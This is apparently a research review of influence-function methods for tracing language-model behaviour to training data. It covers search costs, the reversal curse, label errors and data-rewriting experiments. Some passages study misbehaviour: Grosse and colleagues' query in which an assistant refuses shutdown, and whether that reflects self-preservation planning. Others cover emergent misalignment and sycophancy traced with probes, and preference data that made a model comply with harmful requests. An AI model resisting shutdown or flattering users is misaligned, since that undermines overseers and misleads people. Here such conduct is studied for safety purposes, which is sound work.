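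The right test depends on what the user wants. Someone looking for a source for a model's claim needs documents that state it. BM25 can search 5,000 CATT documents for these in seconds, while computing both EK-FAC and gradient similarity scores for the same number of documents took 39 hours on one GPU. Someone who wants a model to stop giving an answer needs the documents whose removal would have that effect. On FTRACE-TREX, removing every annotated source would have left most of the answers intact.

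## Searches in large language models: what they cost and what they show

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to check a set of influence scores is too expensive. Researchers instead score millions of pre-training documents for their influence on one response, read the highest-ranked ones, and infer from them how the model came to give that response.

### Running a search

Later searches followed the design that Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2023. They fitted the EK-FAC approximation once per model. For each query, they then computed a curvature-corrected gradient, took its dot product with the gradient of every candidate document, and read the documents with the highest scores.

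The document gradients take up most of the compute. Computing them for a whole corpus would cost about as much as pre-training, which was millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat that computation for every query.

One shortcut is to filter passages by their wording first. Grosse and colleagues tried using a variant of BM25 to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This excludes documents related to the query in meaning but not in wording, which were the ones they most wanted to find. In a later talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the filter "unworkable".

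Small candidate sets can also make a method look much better than it is. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on tracing facts, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

Another shortcut is to search a random sample. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so one pass can handle many queries if their vectors fit in memory. Compressing the query vectors let them process about 50 queries at a time, with almost no change in the scores.

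A sample is likely to miss rare documents. If 20 documents state a fact and the sample covers 1 percent of the corpus, the chance that it contains none of them is 82 percent. It probably also misses the passages with the highest scores. Grosse and colleagues found that the top scores followed a power law. For three queries, including the one about shutdown, the fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation, which implies that the highest score grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of passages searched. If the curve holds that far, a corpus 100 times the size of the sample would have a top score at least ten times the sample's.

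The remaining shortcut is to compress the document gradients, store them and reuse them for every query. Grosse and colleagues doubted that this would work well, because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, so few can be safely discarded.

### Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

The searches used four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For the reply in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the top passages for the smallest model shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise irrelevant. One was about Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon the computer Hal, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

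The same change appeared across languages. The researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English passages that had ranked highest for the original. These passages had essentially no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest they influenced the translations as much as they influenced the English version.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that the shutdown reply imitates themes in the training text. They counted the lack of passages about complex plans as weak evidence against the idea that the model was planning to preserve itself. They acknowledged that if the model had learned to plan from many documents, no single one would stand out.

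The difference between small and large models may have another cause. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, but the scores measure influence on the pre-trained models. A small model would assign low probability to much of such a reply, so its gradient might come mostly from a few surprising words, and passages containing those words would then score higher. The trend could therefore partly reflect how well each model predicts the reply.

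"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked the accuracy of its scores against the PBRF, not against retraining. The checks covered small networks and five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, for which the PBRF could only be approximated. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and better than gradient similarity. But the most interesting results come from the 52-billion-parameter model, whose scores were not checked even against the PBRF. The paper states that it does not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

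The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1, and few passages exceeded 0.1. They took this to mean that the responses drew on many documents. However, the top passage for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* quotes it exactly and still scored only 0.009. The model surely learned that sentence from copies of it, but each copy makes little difference when there are many, so low scores don't rule out recitation.

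Exact matches rank first when they exist, which is better evidence against recitation. For six famous passages, the top results always contained the passage itself, but the searches found nothing comparable for ordinary replies. The method can therefore find verbatim sources, although a word search would find them too.

### Why plausible results are weak evidence

Finding a connection between a passage and a reply after seeing the ranking doesn't test the ranking, because readers can easily connect many different passages to the same reply. A story about survival would seem a fitting source for a reply that refuses shutdown, but so would a passage about medical consent, a farewell letter or an argument over unplugging a machine.

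Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarise the top passages for seven queries and interpret how each related to its query. The workers found most of the passages relevant. But they saw only passages the search had selected, so we can't tell how many randomly chosen passages they would have connected to the query too.

The researchers also used plausibility to decide what to display. Passages whose scores came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, so the researchers marked them as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked passage that remained. They left open whether the discarded passages were errors or real influences. If some were real, the displayed examples make the model's generalisation look more thematic than it is.

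### Procedures and answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents that influence answers to factual questions with those that influence simple mathematics, and relied less on reading individual passages. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pre-training documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Both models were given problems on the slope of a line. The smaller was also given two-step arithmetic, and the larger was given linear equations.

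A document containing the answer appeared among the top 500 for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

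A document also tended to have similar scores for two questions that used the same procedure with different numbers, but mostly not for two factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them, instead of retrieving stored answers.

The correlations are better evidence than a list of plausible documents, because the researchers could have found no correlation. They also tested control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. Still, they scored the whole response, including phrases such as "let's multiply", and they acknowledge that some of the correlation seems to come from the format of the steps.

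Redundancy makes the missing answers less convincing as evidence. Many more documents imply that $7 - 4 = 3$ than state a library's opening year, so each document implying the sum would score low even if the model had memorised it. Ruis and colleagues did confirm that their sample contained answers to some reasoning steps that did not rank highly. They found such answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but for only three steps in the slope and equation questions combined. The evidence that models don't rely on available answers therefore comes mainly from simple arithmetic, where redundancy is likely to be greatest.

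The deletion experiment in *MathaMAGICal* supports the conclusion without relying on influence scores. Removing worked examples harmed the paper's small model far more than removing isolated arithmetic facts did.

Code was strongly overrepresented among the most influential documents for mathematical questions. It was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores, so this finding does not show that code helps on balance.

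Ruis and colleagues compared the scores with retraining only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, using five different data orders. Accuracy averaged 0.57 after random removal, 0.43 after removal by gradient similarity and 0.38 after removal by EK-FAC. The scores clearly identified examples that affected accuracy, but the advantage of EK-FAC over gradient similarity was about as large as the variation between runs. One pass of fine-tuning is also a much easier case than pre-training.

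### Searching a whole pre-training corpus

Chang and colleagues compressed the gradient of every passage, so they needed neither sampling nor text filters. They searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web text on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take up about 48 terabytes.

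The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Many of the passages ranked most influential didn't state the fact. Some reinforced the type of answer the relation usually takes, and others made a common name or place more likely in general. Influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text.

They could not retrain an 8-billion-parameter model to test these rankings, so they used what they call a *tail-patch* test, which measures how much one more training step on a retrieved passage raises the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten passages. This is the test on which TrackStar did better than BM25.

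The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because the dot product of two gradients approximates the effect of one training step. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which may be small if the model has already learned everything in the passage. BM25's passages could therefore do poorly even if the model originally learned the fact from them. Yu and colleagues retrained without the sentences that state a fact, which left most answers intact. This result is better evidence that influence and factual support differ.

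### "A is B" and "B is A"

The strongest evidence from these searches is a surprising prediction that proved correct. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top-scoring passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. That order might just be more common in the training text, so they wrote artificial sentences about an invented country and scored them as if they were training data.

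For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", reworded sentences kept a high influence score as long as the name came after the description, but the score fell when the name came first. Deleting everything except the name from the reversed sentence did not change the score further, so its remaining influence came from the name rather than from the link between the name and the office.

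Translation gave a similar result. An English text followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the two halves swapped, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that a model represents the text it has read in its lower layers and works out the next words in its upper layers. Learning a fact stated in one order would then change different parameters from those needed to state it in the other order. They published the finding without training a model to test it, and warned that real training might still generalise in ways influence functions cannot capture.

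A month later, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the missing experiment in *The Reversal Curse*, though they had designed it for their own reasons. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, 30 in each order, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
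|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

They also trained on facts with the name first and then prompted the model with the description. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same training data, which closely matches the influence scores. Both names had appeared in training, so any effect of having seen a name would be about equal for both, and pairing the correct name with the description had no detectable further effect.

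Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the effect persists even with trillions of training tokens, and that adding reversed text to the training data helps. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different objective from Llama's, was about 80 percent accurate on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because Grosse and colleagues studied only models that predict the next token from left to right.

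The prediction deserves weight because it was specific and most people would have guessed the opposite. A word search would have led to the wrong prediction, since it ignores word order. In the talk, Grosse described the fine-tuning results as experimental validation of a hypothesis that came from influence functions.

This is still only one success. Nobody listed the method's predictions in advance and counted how many came true, so readers may have heard of this one because it came true. The prediction also concerns a type of sentence, and a method could get that right while ranking individual documents badly. The explanation involves which layers a gradient changes, so gradient similarity might make the same prediction without any curvature correction. Finally, the confirmation came from fine-tuning, where the approximation should be most accurate.

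### Storage and time

A developer can recompute the document gradients for each batch of queries, or compress and store them. *LoRIF* compares these options on GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries. The LDS in the last column measures how well each method's predictions agree with the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries | LDS |
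|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, largest index | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, largest index | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, medium index | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, smallest index | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.139 |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.058 |
| Representation similarity | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.010 |

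Compression makes later queries fast but loses accuracy, as Grosse and colleagues feared. The largest LoRIF index is about a thousand times the size of the model and still does somewhat worse than EK-FAC. Representation similarity was very good at finding harmful examples in the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, but here it barely predicts the results of retraining.

For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, running 1,000 queries on a 1.3-tebibyte LoRIF index took 14 minutes. The index covered only fine-tuning data. The researchers checked it with the tail-patch test because repeated retraining would have taken too much compute. They also had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the top-ranked example was to each query. The average was 2.9, which suggests that many top results would not look convincing to a reader.

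Heo and colleagues' one-bit method reduced storage further, shrinking each gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. Computing and storing one example's gradient took about a quarter of a second on a single Nvidia B200 processor. At that size and speed, indexing C4 would require 42 terabytes of storage and nearly three years on one processor, or about a day on 1,000.

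A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 512 tokens, would need about 2.3 petabytes of storage and eight weeks on 1,000 processors. These estimates are rough because the time depends on passage length. They suggest that the main obstacle to searching an entire pre-training corpus is now computing a gradient for every document, rather than storage. *LoRIF* also lists this computation as an unsolved problem.

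### Software, access and adoption

Free software now implements most of these methods. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can store gradients on disk, search them quickly and spread the work over several machines. Kronfluence, an older library, provides K-FAC and EK-FAC for models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

The software is of little use without the training data. Ruis and colleagues searched a proprietary corpus, so outsiders can't repeat their search. For models such as Llama and Qwen, only the final checkpoint is available. Quirke and colleagues point out that users can therefore apply methods that follow the training run only to their own fine-tuning.

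Users also have many settings to choose. Bergson offers several curvature approximations, several ways to normalise gradients, optional compression, and scores for whole documents or single tokens. The published searches made different choices:

- Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature and hid passages whose scores came from very few tokens.
- Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient before they read the top documents. They computed the query gradients on a fine-tuned model and the document gradients on the original one.
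- Chang and colleagues gave the query statistics a weight of 0.90 in the curvature matrix for one dataset and 0.99 for another.

There is a reasonable motive for each choice, but any of them can change which documents rank highest. If someone tries several settings and keeps the ranking that looks most plausible, its plausibility is no longer evidence that it is right.

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere have published searches of this kind. Grosse and colleagues studied research models, distinct from those behind Anthropic's commercial assistant, Claude. In its summary of that study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic said it was more excited about extending the method to fine-tuning, where its alignment training takes place. These publications describe research projects and don't report whether the companies routinely use influence functions to choose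 training data or audit products before release, or whether they have decided against doing so.

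## Acting on the scores to change a model

A developer can also judge influence scores by using them to change the model. The developer removes, relabels or rewrites the training examples with the highest or lowest scores, then trains the model again. The test is whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after the same treatment of random examples, or of examples chosen by a method that needs less compute.

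Like the LDS, this test is unaffected by errors in the overall size of the scores, but it is easier to pass because only the ends of the ranking matter. A method that only finds examples on the right topic can also pass, because rewriting those examples may change the model a lot even if the scores are a poor guide to what would happen without them.

### Finding wrong labels

The oldest application is finding training examples with the wrong label. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 percent of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked every email by its *self-influence*, an estimate of how much training on an email changes the model's loss on that same email. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports their labels, so the model would predict an example's wrong label much less well if it had not trained on that example. Checking the emails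 with the highest self-influence first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking them in random order or by highest training loss.

The method works well on MNIST, as Bae and colleagues found with randomised labels. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to MNIST's original labels and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

Influence functions are worse at finding wrong labels on harder images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90 percent of flipped labels on MNIST with under 1 percent false positives, but much less separation between right and wrong labels on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On part of CIFAR-10, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) found over 80 percent of the wrong labels within 300 checks, using a method that relies mostly on forward passes. Finding as many with influence functions-based rankings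 meant checking 75 percent of the training set. The paper's explanation is that self-influence depends on the size of an example's gradient, and mislabelled images can have smaller gradients than correctly labelled ones. That could easily happen here, because the network had trained for 100 epochs and may have fitted the wrong labels too.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about influence on other outputs. Along the axes of the curvature matrix, self-influence is

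$$I(z_m, z_m) = \sum_k \frac{m_k^2}{\lambda_k + \lambda}.$$

A self-influence score squares every component of the gradient, so the components' signs have no effect. If a bug flipped the signs of a random half of the components, differently for each training example, the self-influence scores would not change and the program would find just as many wrong labels. But its scores for any other query would be mostly noise, because those depend on the signs of the products $q_k m_k$.

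The curvature correction doesn't seem essential either. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20 percent of MNIST and found that TracIn, which has no such correction, had about 4 percent higher average recall than influence functions.

### Correcting errors with a few training steps

Influence scores best predict the first few steps of further training, so Schioppa and colleagues suggested using them there. When a model gets a test example wrong, they find the training examples that most influence the prediction and take a few gradient steps on them. This corrected errors in language and image models with far less computation than retraining.

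*FastIF* (2020) had already tried a version of this and explained why it should work. Giving an example slightly more weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by $-\epsilon H^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient. A training step on that example with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g$. The two changes would match if the learning rate were a matrix proportional to $H^{-1}$, so fine-tuning on influential examples roughly imitates retraining with more weight on them.

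But ordinary fine-tuning scales the gradient by a single number, the learning rate, and gradient similarity already estimates the effect of such a step. Successful corrections therefore support the idea that gradients identify useful examples, but they don't show that the inverse Hessian helps. An obvious alternative is to train on the right answer, which one usually has if one knows that a prediction is wrong. *FastIF* tried this too, by fine-tuning directly on the validation examples that it had used as queries.

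### Removing influential sentences from a corpus

Some of the best evidence for acting on influence scores comes from a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 67 million parameters from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the incorrect version ending in "herself". For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by its effect on the model's preference for the correct versions.

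They set aside the sentences that a filter had identified as containing the phenomenon itself. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained the model with the same initial parameters and data order. Finally, they measured accuracy on pairs not used for scoring.

For all 15 phenomena and all five initialisations, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop, averaged over the initialisations, ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less.

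When the sentences most influential for a phenomenon were removed, performance on it fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 when the removed sentences had been chosen for a different phenomenon. So the influence scores did more than identify sentences that are good for learning grammar in general.

This is a harder test than most, because Dai and colleagues trained the models from scratch and deleted sentences in which the filter found no relation to the phenomenon. However, the largest drops tended to be for phenomena the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31 percent when guessing would give 50. The held-out pairs came from the same templates as the scoring pairs, so part of the damage may be to the model's handling of those templates. The researchers also did not compare the scores with gradient similarity, so it is unclear how much the curvature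 correction contributed. They caution that their experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

### Rewriting responses instead of reweighting them

Deletion did much worse in a study of chat models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples of instructions and responses, and used EK-FAC to score each one by its effect on the probability of abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions.

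One example with a high score paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal to give one. An example with a very negative score paired a question about the similarity of two obscure pieces of music with a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples, or 2.5 percent of the data, from each end of the ranking. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with stock replies, either abstaining or agreeing to help. After each change, they fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order and compared the results with those for random examples.

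Deleting or upweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and neither reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples. Some effects were the opposite of what was intended. For example, deleting examples that supposedly encouraged abstention sometimes made the model abstain more. Using other weights, or 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, did not produce a consistent trend.

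Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced responses with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Most negative scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
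| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two selections beat random rewriting by 10 to 16 percentage points in every model. The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. When the most negative examples were rewritten, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 percent, though overall accuracy hardly changed.

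Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested whether OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the model's safety score was 0.84 with the original data and stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 when they deleted or upweighted examples. Rewriting responses to agree with the user lowered the score to 0.63 for random examples and 0.42 for those with the highest influence scores. But on another benchmark, of requests designed to get around safety training, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting influential ones (from 0.79 to 0.35 and 0.33, respectively).

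### What the rewriting results imply about the formula

Influence scores estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight, so deleting or upweighting examples tests them directly, and they predicted the results poorly. Rewriting an example changes its gradient, which the original score does not describe. The success of rewriting shows that the scores were useful for choosing which examples to change, but not that they correctly predict the effects of deleting or upweighting them.

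The formula does give some idea of why rewriting is stronger. Replacing example $z_m$ with a rewritten version $z_m'$ amounts to removing one example and adding another, so the predicted change in the query's loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\big[\,I(z_m, q) - I(z_m', q)\,\big].$$

Deleting an example removes its current effect on the loss, while rewriting it also adds the effect of the new version. Suppose an example scores $-1$ because its response answers an unanswerable question, and would score $+4$ if the response abstained instead. Deleting the example should lower the loss on abstaining replies by $1/N$, and rewriting it should lower the loss by $5/N$. If an example already scores $+3$ because its response abstains, rewriting it to score $+4$ should lower the loss by only $1/N$.

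Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstentions in place of the original responses. They found, roughly, that scores rose in every group and rose most for the examples that had been negative. In three of the four models, rewriting those examples also had the largest effect after retraining. This is only mild support for the formula, because one could guess without an influence function that a model will learn more from correcting a bad response than from rewording a good one.

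The poor results for deletion are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. The scores estimate changes in the probability of particular abstaining replies, but the reported outcome was how often another language model judged a reply to be an abstention. The probability can change without changing that judgement. The models may also have learned to abstain before fine-tuning, in which case no deletion from the fine-tuning data would remove the behaviour. Dai and colleagues deleted the same share of their data and found a much larger effect, but their models had no earlier training, and their accuracy measure was very close to the quantity they had scored.

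In Luo and colleagues' comparison on OLMo2-1B, selection methods that need less compute did not match influence functions at choosing which responses to rewrite. They tried TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient size, training loss, and a *probe*, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Most of these methods performed much closer to random selection than influence functions did. The probe did about as well as influence functions when responses were rewritten to agree to answer, but much worse when they were rewritten to abstain, probably because many of the examples it chose already contained abstentions.

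This is one of the few results in which the curvature correction clearly seems to help with a practical task. But the comparison left out an obvious alternative, which is to have a language model read each example and pick out those that confidently answer an unanswerable question.

The part of the calculation that takes the most compute may not need a large model. Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's scores to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting those examples still generally had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones. This result also suggests that the scores mostly reflect what an example is about, and depend less on how a particular model learned from it.

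### Probes and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A developer who sees this wants to know which training examples caused the general tendency. But an ordinary influence score estimates an example's effect on particular replies, and the words in those replies can dominate the ranking.

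*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of $v^\top a$, where $a$ is the model's activation on the query and $v$ is a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The rest of the formula, including the EK-FAC curvature, stays the same.

They also simplified this score to derive two that take less compute. They first dropped the curvature, then the matrices that relate changes in the parameters to changes in the activations. This leaves the match between $v$ and the slope of the training loss with respect to the activations. *Projection difference* replaces that slope with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt. *Vector filter* leaves out the model's own response, so the score is $v^\top a$ on the training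 example. Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't bound the error at any step, so only experiments can justify using them.

The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The times for the two gradient-based methods exclude the time spent estimating the curvature.

| Method | Seconds | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | No |
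| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Influence function | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |

Kowal and colleagues compared the rankings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each an even mix of good and bad examples. The bad ones contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the examples that a method ranked highest or lowest, fine-tuned again, and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

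All the methods found examples that affected the model's behavior. Fine-tuning Qwen on the whole insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning it on only the most influential examples gave a score of about 10. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits.

The methods that need less compute often matched or beat influence functions. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. But the low-compute methods became unreliable when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour. On the mathematics dataset, vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples, while the gradient-based methods still worked. Wrong sums have no obvious connection with malice, so a method that looks for malicious text can easily miss them.

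The influence functions in this comparison might have performed better with a different setup. Kowal and colleagues estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples and used only the attention layers, whereas Grosse and colleagues had used only the multilayer perceptron layers.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that vector filter rated safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. No other method gave a better combination of the two scores. The differences in evil score are small on a scale of 100, but a developer would have little reason here to compute gradients.

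### Filtering and swapping preference data

The interpretability company Goodfire ran a similar comparison on a problem that arose in ordinary training. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, refuses many harmful requests after its first stage of fine-tuning. The next stage, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains it on pairs of responses to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. After DPO, the model complied with some of the same requests when they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

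In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that the earlier model refused and the later model answered harmfully. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful reply, then averaged these differences to get a single direction. They ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between accepted and rejected responses matched this direction. In many of the top pairs, the prompt was harmful, the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused.

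Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies by 63 percent, with no noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful replies by 78 percent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The responses in the dataset came from 20 language models, and removing every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful replies by 84 percent.

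Swapping a pair removes its original signal and adds the opposite one. At the start of DPO, the swapped pair's gradient is exactly the reverse of the original, so a linear prediction would make swapping twice as effective as removal. That prediction can't hold for a group this large, because doubling removal's 63 percent effect would give an impossible 126 percent.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a language model that rated the toxicity of each response, and with a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe reduced harmful replies more than removing the same number chosen by either alternative, but both alternatives did better than the probe for the smallest group removed. Scoring the dataset on an H100 processor took 12 hours with the probe (about $30) and 128 hours with LESS (about $320). The language model's ratings cost $500.

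These figures leave out the work of finding the 150 prompts. Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 replies to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. Another language model then had to score the resulting 3.2 million replies. The probe and LESS both used the 150 prompts, so this work doesn't change the comparison between them, but the toxicity ratings didn't require such a search.

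LESS is a variant of TracIn and does not use an inverse Hessian. The experiment is therefore evidence that a probe can beat gradient similarity, but EK-FAC might have done better.

### Why a cheaper method is often enough

In these experiments, methods that needed less compute than influence functions often worked as well or better for wrong labels, emergent misalignment and harmful preference pairs, which may explain the low adoption of influence functions. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can retrain the model and measure the result, so the choice of method depends on whether influence scores select better data than a probe or a language model reading the examples. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the scores estimate a well-defined quantity.

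The absolute amount of compute required is a weaker explanation, at least for small models. Dai and colleagues used 190 GPU-hours to fit the curvature and score sentences for 15 phenomena and five models. They used about 5,700 GPU-hours for training, mostly to check the results. If influence functions were reliably better at choosing data, many developers who already do repeated training runs would have enough compute to use them.

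Building a probe requires examples of the behaviour, and so does using an influence function, because its query is such an example. Influence functions therefore have no obvious advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Their more plausible advantage is in finding training data that look unrelated to the behaviour they cause. The mathematics mistakes that made a model malicious are one such case, and the sentences that Dai and colleagues removed may be another, although nobody has tried a probe on them.

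## Experiments that could confirm or refute influence functions

People who say that influence functions are valid may mean any of four claims:

- The computed scores match the quantity that the formula is meant to estimate, such as the PBRF.
- That quantity matches the effect of retraining without the data.
- The documents with the highest scores caused the behaviour in question.
- A developer who acts on the scores gets better results than one who uses a method that needs less compute.

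Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. In Bae and colleagues' image networks, influence scores closely matched the PBRF but barely matched retraining. A method can predict the effect of removing random halves of the data very well and still rank ten irrelevant documents highest. A method can also find real causes without justifying its compute, as in Ruis and colleagues' fine-tuning test, where gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC.

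Success in practice does not establish the other claims either. Luo and colleagues changed models' behaviour by rewriting high-scoring examples, but the same scores were poor predictors of the effects of deleting examples.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish *approximation error*, where a method estimates its own target badly, from *specification mismatch*, where two methods have different targets. Specifying a target means choosing which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, and how training responds to the change. The researchers tested these choices on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, which is simple enough that they could compute each target exactly. The ranking of training images by influence changed when they removed an image instead of giving it extra weight, and when they measured the model's raw output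 for a class instead of its loss. The effects of a single gradient step, which gradient similarity estimates, were almost uncorrelated with the effects of re-optimising the model, which influence functions estimate.

Those rankings were exact, so their disagreement is not evidence about accuracy. Researchers who want to test the computation should therefore compare each method with its own target. To test usefulness, they can ignore the targets and compare all the methods by the result a developer wants.

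### Proposed tests and the objections to them

Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one of 1.2 million images could significantly alter an ImageNet model, and suggested measuring the effects of groups instead. A group's effect is easier to distinguish from noise, but the formula is less accurate for large removals. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of a small MNIST training set, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. A poor prediction for a large group could therefore mean that the individual scores are wrong, or only that their sum doesn't accurately predict the effect of so large a change. Testing groups of several sizes would help distinguish the two explanations. If the only problem is extrapolation, the predictions should improve as the groups shrink, until noise hides the effects.

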